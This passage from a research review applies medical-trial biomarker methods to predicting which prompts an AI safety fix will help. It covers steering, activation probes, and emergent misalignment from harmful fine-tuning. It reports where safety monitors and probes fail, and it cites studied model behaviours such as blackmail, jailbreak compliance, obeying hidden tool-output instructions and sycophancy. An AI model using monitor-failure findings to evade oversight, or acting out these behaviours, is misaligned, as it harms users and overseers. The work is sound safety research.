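| Forecast with *W* and probes | Unsteered answers | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Same probes, real shift in activations | Running the fix | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Copying the most similar direction | Measured side effects of other directions | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

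Running the fix improved the forecast for only one of the three models. Most of the error must therefore come from the probes, which predict the behaviours imperfectly even when the true change in activations is known. Measurement noise explains little of the error, since the reliability of the measured side effects was 0.83 or higher. The best method in the table copies the side effects of the most similar steering direction already tested. A developer with records of past fixes may learn more from those records than from the model's activations.

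The forecasts were better at predicting the direction of a side effect than its size. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, they got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. They were worse at finding the largest side effects than picking the behaviours that tend to change regardless of what the developer steers.

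These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could read well, and only steering directions that had already proved effective. The judge's scores are also open to question, since blinded human raters reproduced its ordering on only four of the 15 main behaviours. Ong and colleagues averaged each effect over up to 96 prompts, so the method can help researchers choose what to monitor during a trial but not which prompts to enrol.

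### Predicting success from the first few tokens

The largest study of whether steering will work on a given prompt uses measurements taken after the steering has begun. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models (Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B) toward 150 concepts, from using emojis to answering like a lawyer, on 50 everyday prompts. They built the steering vectors in two ways. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it, and they tried it at 45 strengths. The other method uses the weights of a trained probe, and they tried it at 18 strengths. All the combinations together give about 1.42 million steered outputs.

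A judge model, GPT-5-nano, labeled the steering in each output as too weak if the concept was missing, successful if the answer was coherent and showed the concept, or too strong if the answer no longer made sense. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600 outputs.

Fan and colleagues dropped every pair of prompt and concept for which the unsteered answer already showed the concept. A success with steering could therefore count as a response, apart from luck in sampling, and the predictor couldn't score well just by recognising prompts that would have succeeded anyway.

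Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of outputs succeeded, depending on the model and method. Weak steering usually did nothing, strong steering produced nonsense, and a range in between worked. The position and width of that range varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts. This is discouraging for enrichment because less variation remains for a marker to predict once the developer has chosen the concept.

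To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues let the steered model generate its first six tokens. They then fed the prompt and those same six tokens to the unsteered model. Since both models had now processed identical text, any difference in their activations came from the steering. They compared the two at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6 and at seven layers, starting with the one where they added the vector. At each point they calculated

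- how far the activations had moved,
- how closely the movement followed the steering vector,
- how much of the original direction remained,
- and how closely the steered activations matched the vector itself.

They also tracked how most of these quantities changed from token to token, and included the strength and length of the steering vector. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict the class from these numbers, using 120 of the concepts, and held out the other 30 for testing.

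They scored the classifier by macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the three classes. It suits this problem because a classifier that never predicted success would be right about most outputs, but its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.67. The table gives the results for the difference-of-means method, as ranges over the three models.

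| Information used | Concepts seen in training | Unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and vector length only | 0.68–0.78 | 0.52–0.64 |
| Comparison of activations only | 0.74–0.76 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Everything | 0.80–0.81 | 0.69–0.72 |

Only the information in the first row is available before steering starts. It was fairly useful for familiar concepts, and on Llama it scored within 0.02 of the full classifier. This is probably because each concept's vector has its own length, so the classifier can identify the concept and match it to the strengths that worked for it. This information includes nothing about the prompt, so it gives every prompt the same forecast at a given strength. The near tie on Llama therefore suggests that the full classifier learned little about differences between prompts there.

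The strength and length were much less useful on unseen concepts, while the comparison of activations still scored above 0.7. This is good evidence that activations differ between successful and failed steering, whatever the concept. A simpler linear probe on the activations at one token and layer could match the full classifier on familiar concepts but lost about 9 to 13 points out of 100 on unseen ones.

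The classifier's mistakes fell mainly on the successes, which are the cases an enrichment trial is meant to find. Across both steering methods, it correctly labelled 87% to 93% of the outputs in which steering was too strong, and 68% to 77% of those in which it was too weak. But it mislabelled 20% to 37% of the successes as too weak, so a developer who used it to pick responders would exclude many of them. It would be more useful for stopping runs that are about to turn into nonsense.

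The classifier is probably most useful for finding the right strength. For each prompt and concept, Fan and colleagues used it to rank all the strengths after six tokens, then generated full answers for up to the 20 most promising. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, with about 11% as many generated tokens. None of the concepts was a safety fix, although a few, such as adding a warning, come close.

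In medicine, an early response test can't spare the patient the treatment, because it is done after treatment has started. A developer loses much less, because generating six steered tokens takes little compute and has no lasting effect on the model. But by then the developer already has a working fix to apply to every prompt, and could finish generating the answers. The early measurement saves computing time and calls to the judge, but the developer can't use it to choose in advance which prompts to test.

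### Entropy and divergence

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, tried to judge how well steering works from the model's predictions for the next token. Their first indicator is the branching factor, the exponential of the entropy of those predictions. The branching factor is 8 if the model splits its probability evenly between eight tokens, and 1 if it is certain of one token. A fall towards 1 can mean that strong steering has left the model stuck repeating itself.

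A high branching factor is ambiguous, though, because the model may be spreading probability across many relevant words or many random ones. The second indicator helps to tell these apart by checking whether steering has moved the model's predictions closer to the words that the steering vector promotes. It does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In one comparison on Gemma 2 9B, two ways of steering towards Christianity produced almost the same branching factors, but only one moved the predictions towards the concept. Its output scored 0.22, against 0.11 for the other.

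Jafari and colleagues tested nine concepts on two Gemma 2 models, with 1,152 combinations of model, concept, method and strength. Their quality score multiplied how well the text expressed the concept by how coherent it was. A regression model that predicted this score from the two indicators and the steering strength explained 47% of the variance in one judge's scores and 54% in another's.

They describe this as predicting effectiveness before the full text exists, but they computed the indicators over 30 tokens, which was the full length of each text. The method is better understood as a substitute for the judge that takes less compute. The result also provides no evidence about differences between prompts, because every text began with "I think".

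### Predicting where fine-tuning will spread

For fixes made by training, the closest evidence comes from studies of harmful training. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. It affects some prompts more than others, and two groups have tried to predict which prompts it will affect, using activations recorded before the fine-tuning.

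Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a single number for each prompt. They ran the prompts and the training examples through the original model and calculated

distance = 1 − (cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the average for the training prompts).

They then fine-tuned the model, tested it on 822 real user requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and had a judge score its answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil). Across 12 combinations of model and training data, prompts closer to the training data tended to get worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and score.

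That correlation of −0.73 overstates how well the method works for a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bin averages, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relationship is linear with random scatter, a correlation of only about −0.23 across individual prompts would produce −0.73 across bins of 20. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

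Two of Li and colleagues' comparisons are still encouraging. Before the fine-tuning, distance had almost no relationship with how harmful the answers were (average correlation −0.07). When they instead used a system prompt to make the original models misbehave, the average correlation over four models was −0.08, although the individual models varied widely. Distance therefore seems to forecast the effect of the training and not just which prompts were already risky.

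For the three training sets of bad advice, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended. Someone reading the prompts might have made a similar forecast without any activations, so a comparison with text classifiers is needed. Open-endedness didn't explain the result for the fourth set, insecure code. The result also depended on how distance was measured. For Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned on insecure code, straight-line distance gave a correlation with the opposite sign because it mostly reflected the overall size of the activations.

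Plain distance was a poor predictor when the wording of a prompt changed but its meaning didn't. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to them, which often changed how harmful the answers were. The correlations between distance and these changes in harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. Fitting a direction in the original model's activations to the fine-tuned model's harm scores worked better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. A developer can measure this marker before fine-tuning, but building it requires harm scores from an earlier round of fine-tuning. Researchers likewise need outcomes from treated patients to set the weights in a medical panel.

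Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted harmlessness scores for individual questions without binning them. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 32B models with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code, and tested them on 320 questions about harmful topics or 1,414 general ones. They sampled at least 50 answers to each question to keep noise low. For each question, they measured how strongly the original model's activations pointed along 150 random directions, then trained a regression model to predict the score after fine-tuning from those measurements.

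On held-out questions, the predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variance, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.47 to 0.72. In the best case, the typical error fell from 24 points to 16 on the 100-point scale. Activations from the pretrained model, before it had learned to follow instructions, did almost as well, explaining 27% to 48%. So at least some of the useful information seems to exist early in a model's lineage.

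The weakness is that Zhang and colleagues predicted the score after fine-tuning, not the change in score. A question that was risky from the start would score badly with or without fine-tuning, and the regression could succeed by identifying such questions. On a separate set of 24 questions, one of the original models had average scores of at least 97, so fine-tuning caused nearly all of any shortfall there. The questions about harmful topics may have had more varied original scores. Subtracting each question's original score would show whether the regression predicts the change.

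### From harmful training to helpful training

Both studies suggest that developers can partly predict how the effects of fine-tuning spread. For several reasons, the effects of a safety fix may not spread in the same way, and the largest improvements may not be on prompts close to its training data.

Harmful fine-tuning usually starts with a model that answers almost every prompt safely, so its answers can get much worse on any of them. But a fix can bring little improvement on prompts where the model rarely fails, however close they are to the training data. Researchers would have to combine a marker of which prompts training will affect with a forecast of how often the model fails on each one.

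Safety training data are also likely to differ from the data Li and colleagues used. They trained on a few thousand examples with a single theme, so the average of those examples was a meaningful point to measure from. Safety training usually covers many topics, and the average may not be close to any of them. Distance to the nearest cluster of examples might work better, but that new marker would need its own test.

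Harm and repair may involve different processes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning may partly erase earlier safety training and let older behaviour return. Consistent with this, their fine-tuned models tended to do badly on the same questions as the pretrained model, though the correlation averaged only about 0.3. A fix has to strengthen a behaviour instead, and the prompts on which a model most easily loses a behaviour may not be the ones on which it most easily regains it.

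Li and colleagues ran one small repair experiment using steering. They fine-tuned Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice, after which 4.5% of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Removing the model's own "misalignment direction" from its activations cut this to 1.3%. When they instead used the direction from a copy of the same model fine-tuned on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about zero, which a developer could have checked before applying the fix. A single case can't establish a marker, and Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity was a poor guide to side effects. But this case does show that a repair can increase misalignment instead of reducing it, depending on which training caused the fault.

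A direct test of helpful training would be simple to run. A developer could take a model that fails on a wide range of prompts, fine-tune one copy on safe answers about one topic, and fine-tune a second copy on neutral answers to the same prompts. The developer would then check whether distance, measured in the original model, predicts the difference between the two copies' failure rates on individual prompts. The test would also need harmless prompts, because training that spreads refusals to nearby dangerous requests may also spread them to nearby harmless ones.

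## Testing whether the panel predicts benefit and not just risk

Most safety probes are prognostic markers because of how they are trained. Researchers label a set of prompts or answers as harmful or harmless and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. These labels don't show what a fix would have changed, so the probe can only learn which units tend to fail. To train a predictive marker, researchers would need each prompt's response, *d*, which they can only get by running the prompt with and without the fix. Fan and colleagues' predictor is a partial exception because they trained it on whether steering succeeded, but it works only once steering has begun.

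A risk score could still stand in for a benefit score for fixes that help most on the prompts where the model fails most often.

### An accurate forecast of failure that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. The critic learned from 7,636 steps, each labelled by whether the task eventually succeeded, and it predicted failure on unseen tasks with an AUC of 0.94. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without the critic and only 35% to 39% with it. The success rates of two other agents fell by zero to seven percentage points.

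The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and *s* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *s*,

and the intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *s* / (*r* + *s*). The critic's accuracy affects *r* and *s*, but so does the agent's ability to cope with an interruption, and Vasudev and colleagues found that the agent mattered more. In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, the agent Qwen3 8B failed 89% of the time, with *r* at about 12% and *s* at about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of four to five points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points.

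Both *r* and *s* include some luck, the critic read text instead of activations, and the failures were ordinary mistakes. But the same arithmetic applies to a safety fix that helps some prompts and harms others.

A risk score also predicts benefit when the fix is to block flagged answers. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained 14-billion-parameter model on harmless data, which weakened its defences so much that 50% of their jailbreak attacks succeeded. Substituting a refusal for every answer that a probe flagged cut the success rate to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. Blocking a harmful answer always removes the failure, and the only disruptions are false alarms, so a good detector of harm is also a good predictor of benefit. It does not necessarily predict the benefit of fine-tuning, steering or system prompts.

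### The product term

Statisticians separate benefit from risk by fitting a model with terms for the treatment, the marker and the product of the two. For a safety fix, the model is

failure rate = *b*₀ + *b*₁*F* + *b*₂*M* + *b*₃*FM*,

where *F* is 1 with the fix and 0 without it, and *M* is the marker score. The coefficient *b*₂ is the prognostic part, the amount by which the failure rate rises with the marker when there is no fix. The effect of the fix on a prompt with a marker score of zero is *b*₁. The product term, *b*₃, is the amount by which that effect changes for each one-point rise in the marker. If *b*₃ is negative, the fix removes more failures from prompts with high scores.

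Two of the invented markers from the introduction show the difference. With *M* set to 0 for low prompts and 1 for high ones, the failure rates in percent are

- 20 − 10*F* + 20*M* for the marker that forecasts risk only,
- and 10 + 30*M* − 30*FM* for the marker that forecasts both risk and benefit.

Both have a large *b*₂, so both would look impressive as detectors of failure. Only the second has a product term.

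A panel can contain both measurements that predict risk and measurements that predict benefit. *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers* presents a model in which one patient characteristic affects only the outcome, another affects only the benefit of treatment, and a third affects both. An analyst who chooses measurements by how well they forecast failure would keep the first and could discard the second, which is the one an enrichment trial needs.

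Because developers can run each prompt both ways, they can simplify the test. Subtracting the equation with *F* = 1 from the one with *F* = 0 gives

*d* = −*b*₁ − *b*₃*M*.

The terms for baseline risk cancel, so the analyst only has to check whether *d* changes with *M*. Each prompt should count once in this test, however many answers the developer draws. Otherwise the analysis would treat 200 prompts with 40 answers each as 8,000 independent observations.

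A significant effect in only one of the high and low groups does not establish that the fix works differently in the two, although it is commonly used to call a marker predictive. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a review of steroid treatment for severe infections, warns against this inference. Suppose failures drop by 10 points in the high group and 6 points in the low group, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which could easily be chance. Testing that difference directly usually takes many more units than testing the average effect. There seems to be no published trial of a safety fix that does this for an internal marker.

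### Points, proportions and odds

Whether a marker predicts benefit can depend on the scale, and the product term changes with the scale. For example, a fix that lowers the failure rate from 40% to 20% in one group of prompts and from 4% to 2% in another halves the rate in both groups, but the absolute reduction is 20 percentage points in the first and 2 in the second.

| Scale | 40% to 20% | 4% to 2% | Difference between groups |
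|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in percentage points | 20 | 2 | Tenfold |
| Share of failures removed | 50% | 50% | None |
| Odds of failure with the fix, divided by odds without it | 0.38 | 0.49 | Small |

Many analysts would use the third scale by default. When each outcome is a success or a failure, the usual method is logistic regression, which *A Novel Approach to Assess the Predictiveness of a Continuous Biomarker* describes as the standard test for a predictive marker. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds, so its product term compares the two figures in the last row.

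Huber, Friede and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Companion Diagnostics*, give an example in the other direction. A drug raises the response rate from 50% to 65% in patients without a marker and from 75% to 90% in patients with it. The gain is 15 percentage points in both groups, but the odds ratios are 1.86 and 3.00. They note that if a treatment works and there is no interaction on one scale, there is usually an interaction on another.

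The exception is a reversal, where a fix reduces failures in one group and increases them in the other. A reversal appears on every scale, which is one reason the IPASS result was so persuasive. *Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers* argues that a marker needs a reversal to guide the choice between two treatments.

Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, thinks this emphasis on interactions is often misplaced, because patients care about absolute benefit, and a treatment that prevents the same proportion of bad outcomes at every level of risk will help high-risk patients most. In his example, chemotherapy for breast cancer in women aged 50 to 69, the proportional benefit was, if anything, slightly smaller when the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes (hazard ratio 0.83, against 0.77 when it had not). But the absolute benefit was twice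 as large, at 1.6% a year against 0.8%. Cuzick makes an exception for drugs that attack a specific pathway, where a marker such as HER2 identifies a different type of disease. He discloses that his institution earns royalties from a prognostic test for prostate cancer.

His argument carries over to safety fixes. In the first example, applying the fix to 1,000 prompts prevents 200 failures in the high-risk group and 20 in the low-risk group, so the developer needs only a risk score to choose between them. The argument assumes that the fix removes a similar proportion of failures everywhere. *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* (Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues, 2026) says that doctors often rely on untested assumptions of this kind, and that evidence of greater benefit in high-risk patients is often lacking. The results from Vasudev and colleagues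 are mixed. The critic helped only on the benchmark where agents usually failed, but MiniMax-M2.1, which failed 84% of those tasks, gained just half a point.

The most useful comparison for a panel is therefore a forecast based on risk alone:

predicted drop = *k* × (failure rate without the fix),

where *k* is the share of failures that the fix removes overall. In the example *k* is 0.5, and the formula gives the correct drops of 20 points and 2 points without any information from inside the model. A panel that can't beat this formula is only a risk score, even if its product term is highly significant in percentage points.

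### Prompts with no room to improve

No fix can improve a prompt that never fails, and this floor effect can make a useless marker look good. Suppose 700 of 1,000 prompts never fail, the other 300 fail 40% of the time, and a fix halves every failure rate. A probe that separates the two groups perfectly would have an AUC of 1 for predicting which prompts improve. But it would only identify the prompts that can fail, and would be useless for choosing among those 300.

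*A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* reports a similar result in a comparison of two classes of blood-pressure drug. Patients at low risk of a heart attack got almost no absolute benefit from one class over the other on any of the three main outcomes.

The floor effect could be large in safety tests. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) ran prompts ten times each on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It tested for behaviours such as complying with harmful requests and obeying instructions hidden in the input. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some runs but not others. The remaining prompts gave the same outcome in all ten runs. Some always produced the unwanted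 behaviour and had plenty of room to improve, but the others never did and had little or no room.

Ten clean answers don't prove that a prompt never fails. A prompt that fails 5% of the time would still give ten clean answers in a row about 60% of the time. A developer can still use a first batch of answers to remove the prompts that seem safe, then test the panel on the rest with fresh answers. If the developer reused the first batch as the baseline, a panel that included the first-batch failure rate would seem to predict improvements that were due to chance.

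### Estimating each prompt's gain

The product term assumes that the benefit changes steadily with the marker score, but the real relationship may be more complicated, especially for a panel with many measurements. An alternative is to predict failure with and without the fix and subtract, using either two separate models or a single model that has the fix as an input. Either way, the models learn mainly to predict failure. If the fix has a small effect compared with the differences in risk between prompts, errors in the two predictions can easily be larger than the gain.

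Causal forests estimate the gain more directly. A causal forest consists of many decision trees, each of which divides the units into groups by their measurements. The divisions are made so that the treatment effect differs between groups, rather than the outcome, as in an ordinary decision tree. Each tree typically uses half of its data to set the divisions and the other half to estimate the effect in each group, which prevents a division that reflects chance variation from exaggerating the effect. The forest then combines the trees to predict the effect for each unit.

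Statisticians developed these methods for trials that show only one outcome per patient. Developers usually have both outcomes for a prompt, so they can fit an ordinary regression to *d*. Causal forests would be more useful for live conversations, which the developer can't replay with the other version because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer.

Whatever the method, the developer should check its calibration, meaning that prompts with a predicted gain of 10 points should gain 10 points on average. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* describes the usual check. The analyst groups units by predicted gain, measures the gain in each group and fits a line of measured gain against predicted gain. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Suppose a panel predicts average gains of 2, 8, 15 and 30 points in four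 groups of prompts, and the measured gains are 9, 11, 14 and 18. The panel has ranked the groups correctly, but the slope is only 0.32, so each extra 10 points of predicted gain corresponds to only about 3 points of measured gain.

Medical models often do poorly on this check. In *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, the best model had a slope of 0.40 on its development data (95% confidence interval −0.66 to 1.61). The slopes for ordinary regression and a method labelled CF, presumably a causal forest, were near zero or negative.

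The result also depends on how many groups the analyst chooses. Sadatsafavi and colleagues avoid grouping by ordering patients by predicted benefit and keeping a running total of the prediction errors. If the model is well calibrated, the total stays close to zero. If its predictions are too extreme, as in the example above, the total rises over the low predictions and falls over the high ones. For prompts, a developer can simply add up *d* minus the predicted gain.

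The panel has to be calibrated and also rank prompts by gain better than the risk-only formula does. Both are needed because a model that predicts the average gain for every prompt is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to select prompts.

### Whether activations add anything to the prompt's text

Even a panel that passes these tests may not need a model's internals. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proves that activations contain no information beyond the text. A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text it has received, so anyone with the text and unlimited computing power could reproduce them. Activations can still be useful because the model has already done work that a small text classifier would have to learn to do. A fair test therefore compares a probe with a good text classifier that has the same information at the same moment.

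Gao made this comparison for several tasks. One was to predict, before Llama 3.2 3B had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. A probe on the model's activations had an AUC of 0.934, against 0.899 for a text predictor that combined word patterns with forecasts from a larger model. At cutoffs meant to limit false alarms to 5%, the probe caught 72% of refusals and the text predictor 61%. Another task was to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. There, adding activations to the text predictor did not reliably improve it. Gao states that none of these results supports a claim about the effect of intervening.

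Guan and colleagues found that text monitors detected harmful answers from Qwen2.5 32B better than probes did. Two language models that read the finished answers had AUCs of 0.995 and 0.996, compared with 0.982 for the best of four probes. The gap was wider in practice. At cutoffs meant to flag 5% of safe answers, the best probe caught 98.6% of harmful answers but flagged 19.0% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard, the better text monitor, caught 96.8% and flagged 5.6%.

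The probes needed much less extra computation because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much as one of the other probes, which had an AUC of 0.971. This is a strong argument for probes in live use, where a probe can scan everything and send only suspicious cases to a monitor that needs more computation, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes. The difference matters much less for an enrichment trial, since running a text monitor once over a few thousand prompts takes little computation.

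Some probes may detect little more than vocabulary. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested a simple probe on eleven collections of safe and unsafe or compliant and non-compliant texts, holding out each collection in turn. Its average AUC was 0.728, the same as that of a classifier based on word counts, but the two differed widely on some collections. On regulatory cases with the stated outcome removed, the probe scored 0.783 and the word-count classifier 0.523.

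Sadhu and colleagues also deleted or replaced the rule that each case was supposed to follow. The accuracy of the probe and of the specialised safety classifiers they tested barely changed. The detectors were responding to the scenario rather than the rule. This is a bad sign for predicting the effect of a system prompt, which is also a rule supplied in text. A probe can't predict which of two rules will help if it gives the same score for both.

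When the units are models, the comparison is between an internal marker and a behavioural test of each model. Every model receives the same prompts, so differences in prompt text can't explain why one model responds to a fix and another doesn't.

### Probes of future behaviour

A marker that detected what a model was about to do would be more promising than one that detected a dangerous topic. Fomin, David and LeVi looked for such markers in three model families and reported three negative results in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026).

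In the first, a direction perfectly separated the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 Coder 32B from those of the original (AUC 1.000), but it never crossed its warning threshold in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe passage. In the second, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly (AUC 0.999) but were much worse at forecasting what the model would do. The best reached an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When Fomin and colleagues trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, it brought no improvement in five of six combinations.

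The third result involved directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. Two versions of the scenario produced indistinguishable activations until the point where their text first differed. Gao's proof implies this, since identical text has to produce identical activations. Fomin and colleagues also compared steering with the emotion directions to steering towards unrelated concepts, such as cats and weather, and found that the emotion steering was less specific than it had first seemed.

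Kortukov and colleagues, also at ICML 2026, had more success. They took answers from four reasoning models, cut them off after each sentence and had the model finish each fragment ten times to estimate the probability of a behaviour at that point in the reasoning. They trained linear probes to predict that probability from the activations at the end of each sentence, using 100 prompts for training and 100 others for testing. The probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, and more than 70% of the time in 20 of 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse in the early stages of reasoning, which suggests that detecting a behaviour and forecasting it require different directions in the activations.

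The two sets of results are compatible because Kortukov and colleagues tested their probes on new prompts from the same collection, while Fomin and colleagues found the worst failures when they changed the subject area. Kortukov and colleagues also measured activations throughout the model's reasoning, when the text written so far may already indicate the likely outcome. They compared their probes with random guesses and with the average for each collection, so their results don't show whether a text classifier given the same sentences would have done as well.

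Their forecasts were good enough to act on. They had the model write several candidates for each sentence and kept the one the probe scored best. In Qwen3 14B, this cut the rate at which the model sided with users who were in the wrong from 69.8% to 33.3%. As with blocking, the risk score worked because the fix was to choose by that score. To predict the gain from a different fix, such as fine-tuning, researchers would have to train the same kind of probe on *d*.

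## Choosing a trial design and its size

No internal marker has yet passed the tests in the previous section, so a developer planning a trial has to decide how much to trust a marker that may be wrong. Polley, Korn and Freidlin (2019), in *Phase III Precision Medicine Clinical Trial Designs*, match the design to the strength of the evidence. If the evidence is compelling that only marker-positive patients benefit, the trial can exclude everyone else. If marker-positive patients probably benefit more but others might benefit too, the trial should test both groups. If the evidence for the marker is weak, the trial should test the treatment in everyone and keep the marker as a fallback.

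### Marker-positive units only

In the simplest design, investigators measure the marker, enrol only the units that have it, and compare the treatment with a control. The BRIM3 trial of the melanoma drug vemurafenib screened 2,107 patients to find 675 with the right mutation in the BRAF gene.

This design is attractive because units that don't respond dilute the average effect, and small effects need large trials. Suppose a developer divides *N* units equally between the fix and a control, and the outcome has variance σ² in each group. The measured effect then has a variance of about 4σ²/*N*. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 90% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect *D* has to be about 3.24 standard errors, so

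*N* = 4 × 3.24² × σ² / *D*².

Let *g* be the share of responders, *d*₁ the effect in responders and *d*₀ the effect in everyone else. A trial of responders has to detect *d*₁, while an unselected trial has to detect the average, *g* *d*₁ + (1 − *g*) *d*₀. If σ² is about the same in both trials, everything else cancels:

(units needed without selection) / (units needed with selection) = (*d*₁ / (*g* *d*₁ + (1 − *g*) *d*₀))².

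Simon and Maitournam worked out this ratio for cancer trials. If a quarter of units respond and the rest gain nothing, the average effect is a quarter of *d*₁, and the unselected trial needs 16 times as many units as the enriched one. If the rest gain half as much as the responders, the average effect is 0.625 *d*₁ and the ratio falls to 2.56.

Those figures assume a perfect marker. Suppose the marker flags 80% of responders (80% sensitivity) and 20% of non-responders (80% specificity). It then flags 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% of all units, and only 57% of those are responders. If non-responders gain nothing, the average effect among flagged units is 0.57 *d*₁, and the ratio drops from 16 to (0.57 / 0.25)², or about 5.2.

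The developer must also screen units to find those to enrol. Simon's *Use of Predictive Biomarker Classifiers in the Design of Pivotal Clinical Trials* therefore also compares the size of the unselected trial with the number of units the selected trial must screen. The table applies both comparisons to three markers when a quarter of units respond.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Effect in non-responders | Unselected trial ÷ units enrolled with selection | Unselected trial ÷ units screened |
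|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | Half of *d*₁ | 2.6 | 0.64 |
| 80% | None | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | Half of *d*₁ | 1.6 | 0.55 |
| 65% | None | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 65% | Half of *d*₁ | 1.2 | 0.52 |

A figure below 1 in the last column means the selected trial has to screen more units than the unselected trial would enrol. A marker with 65% sensitivity and specificity has an AUC of roughly 0.7 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width. That is within the range Khan and colleagues found when they used SAE geometry to sort easy features from hard ones. With a marker this accurate, selection is worthwhile only if enrolling a unit takes far more resources than screening it.

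The treatment's effect on those without the marker matters as much as the quality of the marker. Simon gives an example in which a quarter of patients are marker-positive and the drug halves their death rate. A trial that recruits only these patients for 4.27 years enrols 107 of them and has 90% power. An unselected trial enrols 427 patients in the same time but has only 45% power if the drug does nothing for the rest. If the drug also cuts the death rate in the rest by 20%, the unselected trial has 92.5% power, so selecting patients does not increase power.

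A trial of marker-positive units alone can show that the fix works in those units, but not that the marker predicts benefit, because a fix that helped every unit equally would also pass. The FDA therefore advises limiting this design mostly to cases where data on marker-negative patients are unnecessary or infeasible to collect, for example because the drug's mechanism makes those patients very unlikely to respond.

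Activation panels, which combine many measurements into one score, are far from meeting that standard. Simon (2013), in *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology*, observes that the predictive markers for successful cancer drugs have generally been a single gene or protein. Drug developers have rarely used combined scores to predict response to a specific drug, because such scores often reflect an incomplete understanding of how the drug works.

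Selecting apparent responders also doesn't guarantee that the treatment helps them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, then randomised only those whose irregular beats had fallen by at least 70%. According to the FDA, the drugs more than doubled mortality in these patients. Steering could likewise move a probe's score without improving the model's behaviour, so a developer who enrols prompts because their scores moved should use behaviour as the trial's outcome.

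### All units, stratified by marker

A stratified trial enrols marker-positive and marker-negative units and compares the fix with the control within each group. It can show whether the fix works in each group and whether the effects differ. It suits a marker with good but incomplete evidence, and would be the natural choice for most of the candidate markers from earlier sections.

Testing two groups creates two chances of a false positive. A common solution is to test the marker-positive group first at the full 5% level, and to test the marker-negative group only if the first result is significant. This keeps the overall risk at 5% because, if the fix does nothing, the second test happens only after a false positive in the first.

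Including marker-negative patients need not delay the trial. Simon calculates that a trial needs about 88 deaths, or other outcome events, among marker-positive patients for 90% power to detect a halving of the event rate. If a quarter of patients are marker-positive and both groups have similar event rates, about 264 events will have occurred among marker-negative patients by then, enough for 90% power to detect a one-third reduction in their event rate. However, many marker-negative patients receive a drug that may not help them.

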